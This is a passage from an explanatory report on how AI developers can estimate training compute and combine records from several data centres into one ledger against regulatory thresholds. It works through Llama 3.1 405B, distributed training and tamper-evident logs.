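For a mixture-of-experts model, N should count only the parameters that are active for each token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists a model called Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, and 17 trillion training tokens. That gives 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would give 4.1 × 10²⁵, which is 31 times as much and above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The Commission's version of the formula uses the total number of parameters. The Commission offers it only for dense models, in which every parameter is active, but a developer could easily overlook that condition.

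Long texts add work that N doesn't capture. The part of the model called attention compares each token with others in the same text, so the work per token grows with the length of the text. Based on Epoch AI's table of compute per layer, this adds about 4 × L × W operations per token in each layer during the forward pass, where L is the number of tokens in the text and W is the model's width (how many numbers represent one token). Language models compare each token only with earlier ones, which halves the average. A standard layer has about 12 × W² parameters, so attention increases the total from the simple formula by a fraction of roughly L ÷ (12 × W).

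Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384. Attention adds about 4% to its training compute with texts of 8,192 tokens and about 67% with texts of 131,072 tokens.

The Commission's test for when developers may ignore this extra work seems to contain a mistake. It requires the number of parameters to be much larger than one twelfth of the number of tokens in the text. At 131,072 tokens, a model with a few hundred thousand parameters would pass, and so would every language model on the market. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (Kaplan et al., 2020), which the Commission cites for the formula, instead compares the model's width with one twelfth of the text's length. Llama's width of 16,384 is only 1.5 times the resulting threshold of 10,923, so it would hardly meet the requirement to be "much larger".

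Developers can also disagree about whether to count the token comparisons that a model ignores. Nvidia's benchmark instructions for Llama 3.1 405B give 2.17 × 10¹⁶ operations for a text of 8,192 tokens, 9% more than the simple formula. Counting every pair of tokens would add about 8%, and counting only the pairs the model uses would add about 4%, so Nvidia's figure probably includes the unused pairs.

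Some training methods need fewer than six operations per parameter. If a developer fixes part of a model and trains the rest, the chip does not calculate how much each fixed parameter contributed to the error. Erben and colleagues therefore count four operations for a fixed parameter and six for a trained one.

In reinforcement learning, much of the compute goes to generating text, which needs only forward passes and therefore takes two operations per parameter per token. Suppose a model writes eight answers of equal length to each question and the developer trains it on two of them. For each token of answer length, generation takes 8 × 2 = 16 operations per parameter and training takes 2 × 6 = 12. If the developer put only the training tokens into the formula, it would report 12 of the 28 operations, or 43%. Running a model to score the answers would add more operations.

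Chip-hours are a poor guide to the compute used to generate text. A model writes one token at a time, and the chip has to reread the parameters from memory for each one, so it spends much of its time waiting for data. A developer that applied its pre-training utilisation rate to hours of generation would overstate the compute. Logs of the generated tokens are a better basis for the estimate if they include the answers that the developer discarded or cut off partway.

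Very small models are another exception, because more of their parameters are in lookup tables that turn each token into numbers, and a lookup takes no arithmetic. Epoch AI works through the example of the original transformer, a 2017 translation model with 213 million parameters, about 62 million of them in such tables. Adding up the arithmetic in each layer gives 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, while the simple formula gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸, over a third too much. In Llama 3.1 405B, the table holds about 0.5% of the parameters, so the error is negligible.

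### Counting from the chips

The other method is the one behind the three-site example:

**Training compute = number of chips × time in seconds × peak rate × utilisation**

The developer does not need to know how the model works to use this calculation, which covers forward passes, backward passes and any unusual method. It uses different records from the parameter-based formula.

| Input | Where to find it | Common mistake |
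|---|---|---|
| Parameters | The model's configuration file | Using all parameters of a mixture of experts |
| Tokens | Training and generation logs | Using the size of the dataset |
| Chips and time | Job scheduler, provider's bills | Including time when the run had stopped |
| Peak rate | Manufacturer's data sheet | Taking the rate for another number format |
| Utilisation | Calculated from the training log | Using the share of time the chip was busy |

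A job scheduler is the program that assigns chips to jobs. Meta uses one scheduler, MAST, for training across its data centres, which makes it relatively easy to find how many chips a run used and for how many hours. If the number of chips changes during a run, the European Commission tells developers to calculate the compute for each period separately and add the results.

Utilisation is the hardest input to get right. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) calculates it for an early Llama model with 65 billion parameters, which processed about 380 tokens per second on each A100 chip. Counting six operations per parameter per token gives 6 × 65 billion × 380 ≈ 1.48 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, or 47.5% of the A100's peak rate of 3.12 × 10¹⁴. The paper gives 49.46%, and attention operations, which this count omits, probably account for most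 of the difference.

Utilisation is calculated using the size of the model, so the estimate based on chip time is less independent of the estimate based on model size and tokens than it looks. If the developer calculates utilisation over the whole run and multiplies it by the number of chips, the time and the peak rate, it gets back the operation count it started with. A difference between the estimates then means that the chip hours and the tokens cover different work. Someone comparing the estimates to check a developer's honesty would need a utilisation figure from another source, such as counters in the chips.

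If nobody has recorded utilisation, the estimate depends on a guess. In one of the Commission's examples, an image model was trained for 200,000 chip-hours on A100s. At an assumed utilisation of 50%, its training compute is just over 10²³ FLOP. The Commission generally treats a model that generates language, images or video as general-purpose above that level. Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% as typical for large runs, and at 30% the estimate would be 6.5 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the level.

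### Number precision

Chips can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits. Using fewer bits makes the number less precise but the arithmetic faster, and each halving typically doubles the peak rate. By Nvidia's figures, an H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second in BF16, a 16-bit format, and 1,979 trillion in FP8, an 8-bit format.

The European Commission, the Frontier Model Forum and Epoch AI all count each operation once, whatever its number format. Moving a run from BF16 to FP8 therefore leaves its training compute unchanged, but could cut the chip-hours by almost half. The Forum counts this way because it considers the number of operations the main source of a model's capability. Erben and colleagues add that, for the same number of operations, a model trained in 32 bits performs only marginally better than one trained in 16.

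The peak rate and the utilisation have to refer to the same number format. Suppose a chip performs 800 trillion operations per second in FP8, which is 40% of its FP8 peak. Multiplying 40% by the BF16 peak would cut the total in half. The formats are easy to confuse because Nvidia's H100 data sheet lists 1,979 trillion operations per second both for FP8 and for 16-bit arithmetic, but the 16-bit figure applies only to models in which half the parameters are zero, a condition most training runs don't meet. MedBERT's developers reported neither the number format used to train this older medical language model nor whether they had used the chip's fast matrix units, and Epoch AI says the missing details could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

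Large training runs often mix number formats. Erben and colleagues advise using the rate for the format used in the matrix multiplications, since other operations add very little to the total. If jobs in different formats share a chip, they would use the peak rate of the smallest format, which may overstate the total but won't understate it.

Their advice on extremely low precision is less convincing. They consider BitNet, a design that replaces multiplications with simpler operations, and suggest that the six in the formula could fall as low as 0.16, which is six divided by the roughly 38-fold energy saving. But the formula counts operations, not energy. Removing every multiplication and leaving the additions would cut the count by about half, so the six would fall only to about three.

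### Llama 3.1 405B, counted both ways

Leading developers now publish too little for outsiders to work through both methods on a recent model, but Meta published enough in 2024 to do so for Llama 3.1 405B. Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, reports 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained the model on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The simple formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost exactly the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Meta had budgeted.

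Planned and actual inputs still differed. Meta had calculated from small trial runs that the best use of this budget was a model with 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens, which would take 4.0 × 10²⁵ operations by the formula. That is 5% more than the actual run used, so a ledger based on the plan would need correcting afterwards.

The hardware-based estimate uses the 30.84 million H100-hours listed in Meta's model card, or 1.11 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. The paper reports an MFU of 43% on 8,192 chips, 41% on 16,384 chips and 38% on 16,384 chips with the longest texts. At an MFU of 41%, the estimate is 1.11 × 10¹¹ × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.41 ≈ 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 19% above the result from the simple formula.

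| Method | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Simple formula | 3.79 × 10²⁵ |
| Detailed count by Erben and colleagues | 4.06 × 10²⁵ |
| Chip-hours at 38% MFU | 4.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Chip-hours at 41% MFU | 4.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Chip-hours at 43% MFU | 4.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Chip-hours at 41% MFU, less 10% for lost time | 4.05 × 10²⁵ |

Attention explains part of the gap. About 5% of the training used very long texts, and Erben and colleagues get 4.06 × 10²⁵ when they account for this. The rule of thumb above gives nearly the same result, adding 4% for the short texts and 67% for the long ones, or about 7% on average.

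Lost time can explain much of the remaining difference. The run stopped 466 times in one 54-day period. Meta says useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time, so up to 10% of the chip-hours may have contributed no useful training. If the loss was the full 10%, the hardware-based estimate falls to 4.05 × 10²⁵, which matches the detailed count almost exactly.

I would not read much into so close a match.

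The actual loss may have been smaller than 10%, and the result also depends on how Meta counted attention in its utilisation figures. Some of the chip-hours may have gone to work other than pre-training, which is all the token count covers. According to a copy of the model card in Nvidia's catalogue, Meta also ran fine-tuning, annotation and evaluation on its production computers.

The 54-day period is also shorter than the whole run, although the two are easy to confuse. The model card lists 30.84 million chip-hours, which correspond to about 78 days on 16,384 chips. Running that many chips for 54 days takes 21.2 million chip-hours, which would give 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

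### Needed operations and performed operations

The estimates for Llama use model FLOP utilisation (MFU), which leaves out repeated work and can therefore be far below hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU). Suppose a run needs 10²⁵ operations by the model's mathematics, but the chips perform 1.5 times as many. The developer uses 10,000 chips, each with a peak rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, for 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. At their peak rate, the chips could have performed 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, so the MFU is 40% and the HFU is 60%.

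Multiplying the chips' capacity by a hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) of 60%, which counts recomputation, gives 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while using a model FLOP utilisation (MFU) of 40%, which leaves it out, gives 10²⁵. The European Commission's formula uses average "GPU utilisation" without specifying which of the two it means. MFU fits better because the Commission lets developers leave out recomputation. A developer that used HFU could report a run of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP as 1.2 × 10²⁵ and cross the threshold unnecessarily.

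Recomputation alone would rarely raise the count by half. If the chips repeat the whole forward pass once, they perform eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, or 1.33 times as many. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* quotes a formula for training time from Megatron-LM, Nvidia's training software, that uses eight for this reason. A factor of 1.5 would also require other extra work, such as processing the blank tokens that programs add to make texts equally long. For most of Llama's pre-training the difference was probably small, because Meta had reduced memory use enough to avoid this kind of recomputation on texts of 8,192 tokens.

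### How large the errors are

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had published the necessary details. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They also cite an earlier study in which the methods never differed by more than a factor of two. A factor of two shouldn't be taken as a limit, since one standard deviation above the average for the 23 models is 2.08.

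They suggest that developers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. In their annex they give the harmonic mean instead, but for Llama both means give about 4.1 × 10²⁵. Averaging helps when both estimates contain random errors. It helps much less when one estimate includes work that the other leaves out, because the average then matches neither counting rule.

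The Frontier Model Forum's 5% allowance covers deliberate simplifications, such as ignoring the lookup table or the small network that chooses between experts. The final figure can still be off by more than 5%. Leaving out attention would have been within the allowance if Llama had trained only on texts of 8,192 tokens, but it also trained on longer texts, which bring the omission to about 7%.

The Commission allows a 30% margin for overall error, in the developer's best judgement, and requires the developer to document its assumptions and uncertainties. Both main estimates for Llama fit within this margin, but it is wide near a threshold. The Commission measures it from the reported figure, so a developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could be within the margin even if the true total is 1.04 × 10²⁵.

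Sources disagree on which method is better. The Forum calls the parameter-based formula more precise, and Epoch AI prefers it because outsiders usually have to guess utilisation. Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware-based method for regulation, since it is simple and reveals less about a model's design. A developer has its own utilisation records, so Epoch AI's objection matters less for an internal ledger. The hardware-based method suits measuring whole stages of training, while the formula is better when a rule counts one technique but not another.

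### Counters and profilers

Software can do some of the counting. PyTorch, a widely used library for building and training models, includes a tool called FlopCounterMode. While it is on, it records each operation the program calls and uses the sizes of the matrices to calculate how many arithmetic operations that takes. For example, multiplying a matrix of m rows and k columns by one of k rows and n columns counts as 2 × m × k × n arithmetic operations. The tool can also list the count for each part of the model, which helps with designs too complicated for the simple formula.

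FlopCounterMode counts only operations for which it has a formula. Leaving out simple additions hardly affects the total, but the tool also misses the fast routines that developers write for the heaviest calculations, unless someone supplies a formula for them. It counts recomputation, because the program calls the same operations again, so a developer following the Commission's rule would have to subtract the repeats. It also covers only the process in which it runs. For a run on thousands of chips, someone has to add up the counts from all the processes and multiply the total for one training step by the number of steps, which gives the wrong result if the length of the texts changes during training.

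Hardware profilers measure what the chip does. Nvidia's Nsight Compute reads counters of executed instructions, including those in custom routines. It often has to run the same piece of a program several times to collect its measurements, so it is far too slow to use for a whole training run. Nvidia's monitoring software for data centres, DCGM, adds little enough overhead to run continuously, and it can report the share of time that a chip's matrix units are active. To convert that share into FLOP, the developer also needs the chip's peak rate for the number format used. Neither tool can show whether an operation was a repeat or which model it was for.

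The "GPU utilisation" percentage in Nvidia's basic monitoring tool is the share of time the chip was running any program at all, and it can be close to 100% even while the chip waits for data. Someone who put 100% into the hardware formula for Llama would get 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 2.7 times the detailed count.

Estimating a run's compute from a short sample introduces a small error. Meta found that the speed of its Llama training run varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day, because the chips slowed in the midday heat. Logging every chip throughout the run would avoid this error, but Erben and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every 30 minutes, which makes logs for each chip unwieldy. They suggest that regulators instead accept the average number of chips in use, the average utilisation and the total running time.

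## How can the records of several data centres be combined into one ledger?

A combined ledger starts with the records that each site's job scheduler already keeps, which show which chips it assigned to a job and when the job started and stopped. These records are enough to calculate chip-hours, but they don't show which model the job was for or how many operations the chips performed. The developer has to add both, in the same form at every site.

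### From one job to a company total

The developer can use a run identifier to link jobs to a model. It assigns this code when it approves a training run, and every job in the run carries it, whichever site the job is on. The table gives a possible entry for the hypothetical three-site run, covering the first ten days at rented site C. The entry is for a model with a trillion parameters, all active, so each token takes 6 × 10¹² operations.

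| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | R-17 | Developer's list of approved runs |
| Job number | C-8821 | Scheduler at site C |
| Purpose | Pre-training | Team that submitted the job |
| Chips | 20,000, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | Scheduler and data sheet |
| Start and stop | 1 March to 11 March, midnight UTC | Scheduler |
| Chip-hours | 4.8 million | Chips × hours |
| Tokens processed | 1.152 trillion | Training log |
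| Training compute | 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Tokens × 6 × 10¹² |
| MFU | 40% | Training compute ÷ peak capacity |
| Reason for stopping | Hardware fault, continued as C-8834 | Scheduler and engineers |

The team picks each job's purpose from a fixed list that includes pre-training, generating synthetic data and serving customers. Recording the purpose works better than recording whether the job "counts", because the developer can then calculate a total under any of the counting rules.

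Next, someone at each site compares the entries with the total chip-hours the site could have supplied. Suppose site A has 45,000 chips and site B has 22,000 over the 60 days. At site C, the developer has reserved 20,000 chips for 35 days, although the run there lasts only 30. The figures below are in millions of chip-hours.

| Site | Available | Run R-17 | Other declared uses | Idle or broken | Unaccounted |
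|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64.8 | 57.6 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| B | 31.7 | 28.8 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0 |
| C | 16.8 | 14.4 | 0 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Company | 113.3 | 100.8 | 6.5 | 5.7 | 0.3 |

The provider at site C bills for reserved chips whether or not they are working, so its bill shows 16.8 million chip-hours. Treating the bill as a record of use would overstate the run at site C by 17%. The bill is still a good check, because the provider prepares it independently and the customer can hardly alter it. The run's hours and the idle hours should add up to the billed hours, as they do here.

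At sites the developer owns, there is no bill for the chips, so the developer can check its job records against its inventory of installed chips and its electricity meter readings. Servers draw much more power when working than when idle, so meter readings can reveal a busy week that is missing from the job records. They can't confirm the number of operations, because power doesn't rise in proportion to that number.

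The 0.3 million unaccounted chip-hours at site A are only about 0.3% of the fleet's time, but at 40% utilisation they come to 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP, about four times the level above which the European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose. The developer should therefore decide in advance how large a gap it will investigate, and set that limit both in FLOP and as a percentage.

The developer calculates the company total by adding up each run's operations across the sites. Adding chip-hours works in this example only because all the chips are the same.

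### Errors where the sites meet

Restarts can easily lead to double counting. When the fault stops job C-8821, the scheduler starts job C-8834 for the remaining 20 days. If the record for C-8821 stays open until the end of the run, the ledger shows 50 days of work on chips that worked for 30. The extra 9.6 million chip-hours would add 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP that no chip performed. Checking that the chip-hours recorded at a site don't exceed the number of chips times the hours that passed catches this error.

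The token logs contain a smaller overlap because the second job repeats the steps taken since the last saved copy of the model. The chips processed those tokens twice, so counting them twice is a mistake only if someone reports the repeats as extra training data. The ledger entry can list both the tokens processed and the tokens that shaped the final model.

A run's name can also change when the run moves between sites. Suppose the engineers at sites B and C register their part of the run as a new project. The ledger then shows two models, at 8.3 × 10²⁵ and 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, both below a threshold of 10²⁶, although there is only one model, at 1.45 × 10²⁶. Engineers can guard against this by recording a hash of the saved model that each job loads and of each copy it saves. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice two different files never share one. If a job at site B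 loads a file that site A saved, the matching hashes link the two jobs even if their project names differ.

Differences in units can also cause errors. One provider may bill by the chip and another by the server, which often has eight chips, so mixing the two can make a site's total wrong by a factor of eight. If one site logs local time and another logs UTC, an eight-hour offset on 20,000 chips puts 160,000 chip-hours in the wrong month. This makes the monthly comparison with the bill inaccurate but doesn't change the run's total. Chips may also run below their data-sheet clock speed, for instance to save power. Counting operations from tokens avoids this problem, because slower chips then show a lower MFU.

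The provider at site C cannot supply the names of individual jobs. One line on its bill may cover a training run, several experiments and a week of idle time, so the developer can use the bill to check only the total of its own entries.

### When all sites train in step

How a developer spreads one model over several sites affects what each site's records contain. In synchronous training, every site works on the same step at the same time. Google used this method for the largest version of its first Gemini model, according to *Gemini* (2023). It grouped its chips into "superpods" in several data centres. Each superpod held a copy of the model, divided among its chips, and processed different data. Google then combined the results over fast links so that every copy of the model received the same update.

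The records from such a run match closely. A delay at one site appears at all of them, and each site logs the same number of steps. If three sites each record a million steps, the run took one million steps. If each log gives the tokens for the whole group, adding the three logs overstates the training compute threefold. The ledger therefore needs each site's own share of the tokens.

Google trained Gemini 2.5 on several pods of 8,960 chips each, in more than one data centre. A single program coordinated all the chips, so one central log could cover the whole run. Google reported in *Gemini 2.5* (2025) that the chips were computing 93.4% of the time, and that about 4.5% of the computed steps were repeats or steps that engineers had undone. If those steps took as long as the others, about 11% of the time contributed nothing to the final model.

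A ledger has to treat these two losses differently. The chips were idle for 6.6% of the time, so multiplying all chip-hours by a utilisation measured only while the run was working would overstate the number of operations. The chips did perform operations in the 4.5% of steps, but a count based on the final training data would miss them. The planned number of chips is also only an approximation, because hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour, and after a failure the system dropped a group of chips and carried on at about 97% of its usual speed.

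### When sites train separately and average

Synchronous training needs very fast links because the sites exchange results at every step. Researchers at Google DeepMind developed DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) to reduce this traffic. Each site starts with the same model, trains its own copy on its own data for H steps, and then calculates how much its parameters have changed. A central program averages the changes from all the sites, uses the average to update the shared model, and sends the updated model back. The sites communicate only once every H steps, which cuts the total traffic by a factor of H.

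In the original method, a slow site still held up the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that removes most of that waiting. Its central program can proceed with a minimum number of sites, which can be as few as one, and waits briefly for others if there is time to spare. It exchanges the model in 24 pieces, one at each step, while the sites keep training.

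This method leaves better records in one respect, because each site sends the central program its step count and the number of steps and tokens it has processed since it last received each piece of the model. But the token counters return to zero with every update, so at the end of the run they cover only the last few steps. A ledger would have to store the messages throughout the run. The system can also log the order of events precisely enough for engineers to replay the run. This would let them recount a disputed stretch, but they would have to repeat the computation.

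The weights the central program uses for averaging would be a poor way to attribute compute to sites. The program calculates each site's weight by multiplying its tokens by its tokens per step, so a site with larger steps gets extra influence. Suppose that since the last update site A has processed 48 million tokens in 24 steps and site C has processed 24 million, also in 24 steps. Site A did two thirds of the computing but gets four fifths of the weight. A site that misses an update gets no weight, and the next piece of the model it receives overwrites its recent work on that piece. A ledger built from the weights would therefore leave out computation that took place.

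Sites can also join and leave during a run. In one experiment, the researchers started with four groups of chips and at times raised the number to 16. Training took 38% less time than with four groups throughout, for the same total number of operations. The ledger for such a run would need a new entry whenever a group joined or left, with all entries under one run identifier. The researchers also mixed two types of chip in one run, and the slowest group was 18% slower than the fastest. Dividing the training compute equally between sites would be wrong here even if every site had the same number of chips and ran for the same time.

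The results on efficiency are promising, though they come from small models. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, a chip failed every 26 seconds. With the chips split into eight separate groups, they did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for synchronous training that could continue with fewer chips. A chart in *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), the announcement on Google DeepMind's website, gives 27% for the conventional method, in which training stops until the failed chips are working again. The fairer comparison is 58%, because Gemini 2.5's training could already continue with fewer chips.

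The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the US, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In the announcement's benchmark comparison, average accuracy was 64.1% with the new method and 64.4% with the conventional one, a negligible difference. But the largest test for which the paper gives a token count used 5 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, or about 3 × 10²² FLOP. Training Llama 3.1 405B took over a thousand times as much compute. The team expects the method to compare better with conventional training as models grow, but nobody has published a test at that scale.

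Covenant-72B, a model trained with a related method, also lost little time to communication. It spent 94.5% of its training time computing, according to Rahman (2026) in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*

It is still unclear how efficiently the largest runs can be spread across data centres. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* infers from developers' continued interest in giant data centres that spreading out a run is still considerably less efficient. This evidence is indirect, since developers also want large sites for other purposes. The article adds that reinforcement learning is easier to spread out because it needs fewer exchanges between chips. If developers move that work to more sites, text generation will account for more of the compute in the ledger, and chip-hours are a poor guide to the number of operations it uses.

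Low-communication training also makes the run identifier more important. In the team's simulation with eight data centres, it cut the required bandwidth from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84. Heavy traffic between two sites suggests that they are working on the same model, but traffic of less than one gigabit per second could easily have another purpose.

### The accounts of the Large Hadron Collider's grid

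For years, physicists have kept a central account of the computing they do at many sites. The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator at CERN, produces more data than one data centre can analyse. Its computing grid, the WLCG, combines about 1.3 million processor cores in 164 data centres that belong to many institutions.

EGI is the European federation of computing centres that shares the accounting system. According to its page *APEL*, software of the same name gathers usage data from the sites into a central database. According to WLCG's *HEPscore Accounting Workflow Integration* (2024), a program at the site reads the logs of the batch system (the grid's term for a scheduler) and stores them in a local database, and another program sends them to the central repository. Summaries then go to a web portal, where users, site administrators and the public can see different levels of detail.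 EGI's *MAN09 Accounting data publishing* requires sites to register each machine that sends records, so that each record's sender can be identified.

The grid's processors vary much more than an AI developer's chips, and one can do as much work in an hour as another does in several. Each site therefore declares a speed score per core, which is multiplied by the hours worked. For example, 100 hours on a core with a score of 10 are recorded as 1,000 units, and 100 hours on a core with a score of 15 as 1,500. From 2009 the sites took the score from a test called HEP-SPEC06. In April 2023 the grid adopted HEPScore23, which uses the physicists' own programs.

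Changing the unit took much longer than choosing it. Software developers had to change the message format, the database, the central software and the portal, and in February 2024 they hoped to finish by mid-March. In October, 18 months after the grid adopted the new test, EGI (2024) still listed the changes as being tested between sites, repository and portal. An AI company has more authority over its own sites than the grid has over its members, but it might face similar delays with outside providers.

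The declared scores were often wrong. *Optimisation of ATLAS computing resource usage through a modern HEP Benchmark Suite* (Szczepanek, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) compared the declared speed of each group of machines with the speed measured by a test job sent every four hours. Of the 72 sites with complete data, 32% had a discrepancy of more than 25%. At one site the processors were almost twice as fast as declared.

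Most of this seems to be due to neglect. Administrators had set up 80% of the machine groups by copying older ones, and 50% had inherited the old score. Another cause was a decision to convert old scores to new ones one to one. The correct rate for some processors from 2012 was 0.7, so those machines seemed faster than they were.

Across all the sites, the errors nearly cancelled out, and the measured total was 6% above the declared one. This is reassuring for planning the whole grid's capacity, but much less so for assessing one site or one job. Likewise, an AI developer's company total could be nearly right while its figure for a particular model was badly wrong.

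The tests took only 0.06% of the machines' time. A developer could similarly run a short training job with a known number of operations at every site and compare its speed with the speed calculated from the ledger. This comparison would catch a wrong chip type or an outdated peak rate.

EGI runs a "sync test" that compares the number of jobs in a site's own records with the number in the central repository. The test showed that data for March 2015 had been lost, and EGI told the affected sites to send the month again. They could do so because they had kept local copies. An AI developer's sites should likewise keep their original records after sending them to the central ledger. The sync test compares only the number of jobs, so a record with the wrong duration or number of processors would pass.

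Each data centre can send the central ledger a record of every job or only a summary. Summaries are smaller and reveal less about each job, but the staff who keep the ledger can't search them for duplicates. They have the same problem when a rented data centre sends the developer only a monthly total.

The grid's accounts are less useful as a model for AI chips. EGI (2016) listed among the unsolved problems that several jobs could share one graphics processor and that batch systems didn't attribute the use to any of them. AI developers mostly avoid this in large training runs, because one job has exclusive use of each chip.

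### Slurm and the shared US supercomputers

Slurm, a scheduler that many supercomputing centres use, has built-in accounting that can collect job records from several clusters in one database. The database stores the cluster's name with each job, because two clusters can issue the same job number. Administrators can give each type of hardware a weight, so that an hour on a fast chip counts more towards a project's usage than an hour on a slow one. They often choose weights to reflect price or scarcity, so the weighted total is not a count of operations.

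In Slurm, restarts can cause the opposite error from the one at site C. When Slurm restarts a job after a failure, it can keep the old job number, and its reporting tool normally shows only the latest attempt. The standard report may therefore omit the hours the job ran before the failure.

The database can also miss jobs entirely. In SchedMD's *Ticket 21340* (2024), a support request to the company that develops Slurm, a customer compared the list of running jobs with the accounting records and found that they didn't match. The support engineer concluded that the system may not have recorded jobs properly for a few periods. A developer could automate the same comparison at each site.

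In the US, researchers can apply for time on shared supercomputers through a national programme called ACCESS. They receive credits that they can exchange for time on different machines, at a rate that depends on the machine, so one allocation can cover several sites. A central office can easily add up the credits, but they measure how much a project may use rather than how many operations it ran. To calculate the operations, the office would still need the type of chip, the hours and the utilisation.

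### Logs that reveal later changes

All these systems let authorised people correct old records, which is necessary but also makes it possible to falsify them. In an append-only log, nobody can edit or delete an entry, so anyone who finds a mistake has to add a correction that refers to the original.

The log enforces this with the same kind of fingerprint that links saved models. Each entry includes the fingerprint of the previous entry. If someone later changes the 20,000 chips in job C-8821 to 10,000, the entry's fingerprint changes and no longer matches the copy in the next entry. To hide the change, they would have to recalculate every later entry. A developer that controls the whole log could do that in seconds, so it needs to give the latest fingerprint regularly to an outsider, such as an auditor. Any recalculated log would then not match the fingerprint the auditor holds.

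Digital signatures also identify who made each entry. Each site signs its entries with a secret key, and others can check the signatures without having that key. Signatures are most useful at site C, where the provider can hold its own key and sign the number of chips and hours. If the developer holds the keys for every site, the signatures show only that somebody with access to those keys approved the entries.

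These measures don't ensure that the entries are true or complete. If an engineer enters a false count of 10,000 chips on the first day, the log will preserve it with a valid signature. A job that nobody enters will not appear in the log.

With the log, a dishonest developer has to enter any false figures during the run, before it knows the final total, and keep them consistent with the bills and meter readings that follow. Without the log, it could wait until the run ended and, if the total was 5% above a threshold, trim a few entries. Frequent entries make falsification harder. If a site signs its records only once a month, its staff have a month to adjust them.

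### A standard report from every provider

A developer that rents from several providers has to translate each one's records into its own format. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that providers should issue usage reports in a standard format, so that customers can track their combined use across providers. It also wants standards for recording compute within companies. Many large companies already log compute by project, but CSET found that there is no generally accepted standard and that divisions of the same company sometimes measure compute differently.

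CSET compares combining compute records to financial accounting. A company can hold accounts at several banks and still produce a single set of books because accounting principles and software are shared across the economy. This also lets outsiders compare one company's accounts with another's. CSET proposes that standards bodies, such as NIST in the US and ISO internationally, work with the companies that already have internal systems.

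The comparison holds for the format, but chip-hours are not interchangeable in the way that dollars at different banks are, since one chip-hour at one site may represent as much compute as three at another. A common format would have to include the type of chip, the number format and the measured activity as well as the hours. It would also have to specify whether utilisation includes repeated operations, because otherwise two providers could enter different quantities in the same field. CSET notes that many existing tools estimate compute rather than measure it, and that others work with only one vendor's products.

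Even a detailed standard report would not show which model was being trained. An optional field for the customer's run identifier could solve this. The provider would copy the identifier onto the bill without having to understand it, and the developer could then match each line of the bill to a run automatically. The provider couldn't confirm that the identifier was correct, but it would have a dated record of what the customer called the run at the time.

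## Does it matter whether control of money and chips is central or dispersed?

Different people can hold the four powers that matter for a developer's compute accounts: buying or renting chips, allocating them to teams, starting runs on them, and recording what each run used. In the three-site example, the finance department might sign the contract for site C, a research committee might assign the site to run R-17, an engineer might start the jobs, and an infrastructure team might keep the ledger.

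A company-wide ledger needs central recording but not central control of money and chips, as in the physicists' computing grid. A central budget also doesn't guarantee a good record. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune article based on six unnamed sources, that OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter. But one source said the company had no clear way to calculate the share it had publicly promised to one team.

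Who allocates the chips still matters, because it affects who can stop a run and who has a reason to mislabel one.

### Committees, budgets and markets

In the simplest arrangement, a committee of senior managers decides which projects get which chips. Google appears to work roughly this way. According to *Google's own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in The Star, Google's AI researchers compete for chips with the search business and paying cloud customers, and mostly get them for priorities such as the Gemini models. Andrew Dai, who has since left Google, said that a large training run in 2024 led the company to pause some research projects for about a quarter. The report relies mainly on named former employees, who are better sources than anonymous ones, but several of them now run start-ups and have a reason to describe Google as a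 hard place to get chips. Google confirmed only that it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" for setting priorities.

Published accounts disagree on who wins this competition. Alphabet's chief executive says that leaders make sure Google DeepMind has what it needs to build the best models, and Techzine's *Google prioritizes AGI over cloud customers* takes the same view. SemiAnalysis, an analyst newsletter, concluded in 2026 that the cloud business had won. Settling the question would require a breakdown of Google's chip-hours by use.

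Anthropic rents computing capacity from many companies but allocates it centrally. Its stock-market prospectus describes computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", as Downing reports, but doesn't disclose how the company decides the split between training, research and customers. The prospectus is good evidence of central allocation because a company is legally liable for misstatements in it. Anthropic also wrote its own software to spread work over its different types of chip, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*, which relays a Fortune report. That software has to track which chips are free and where each job goes, so it probably already holds much of the information a ledger requires.

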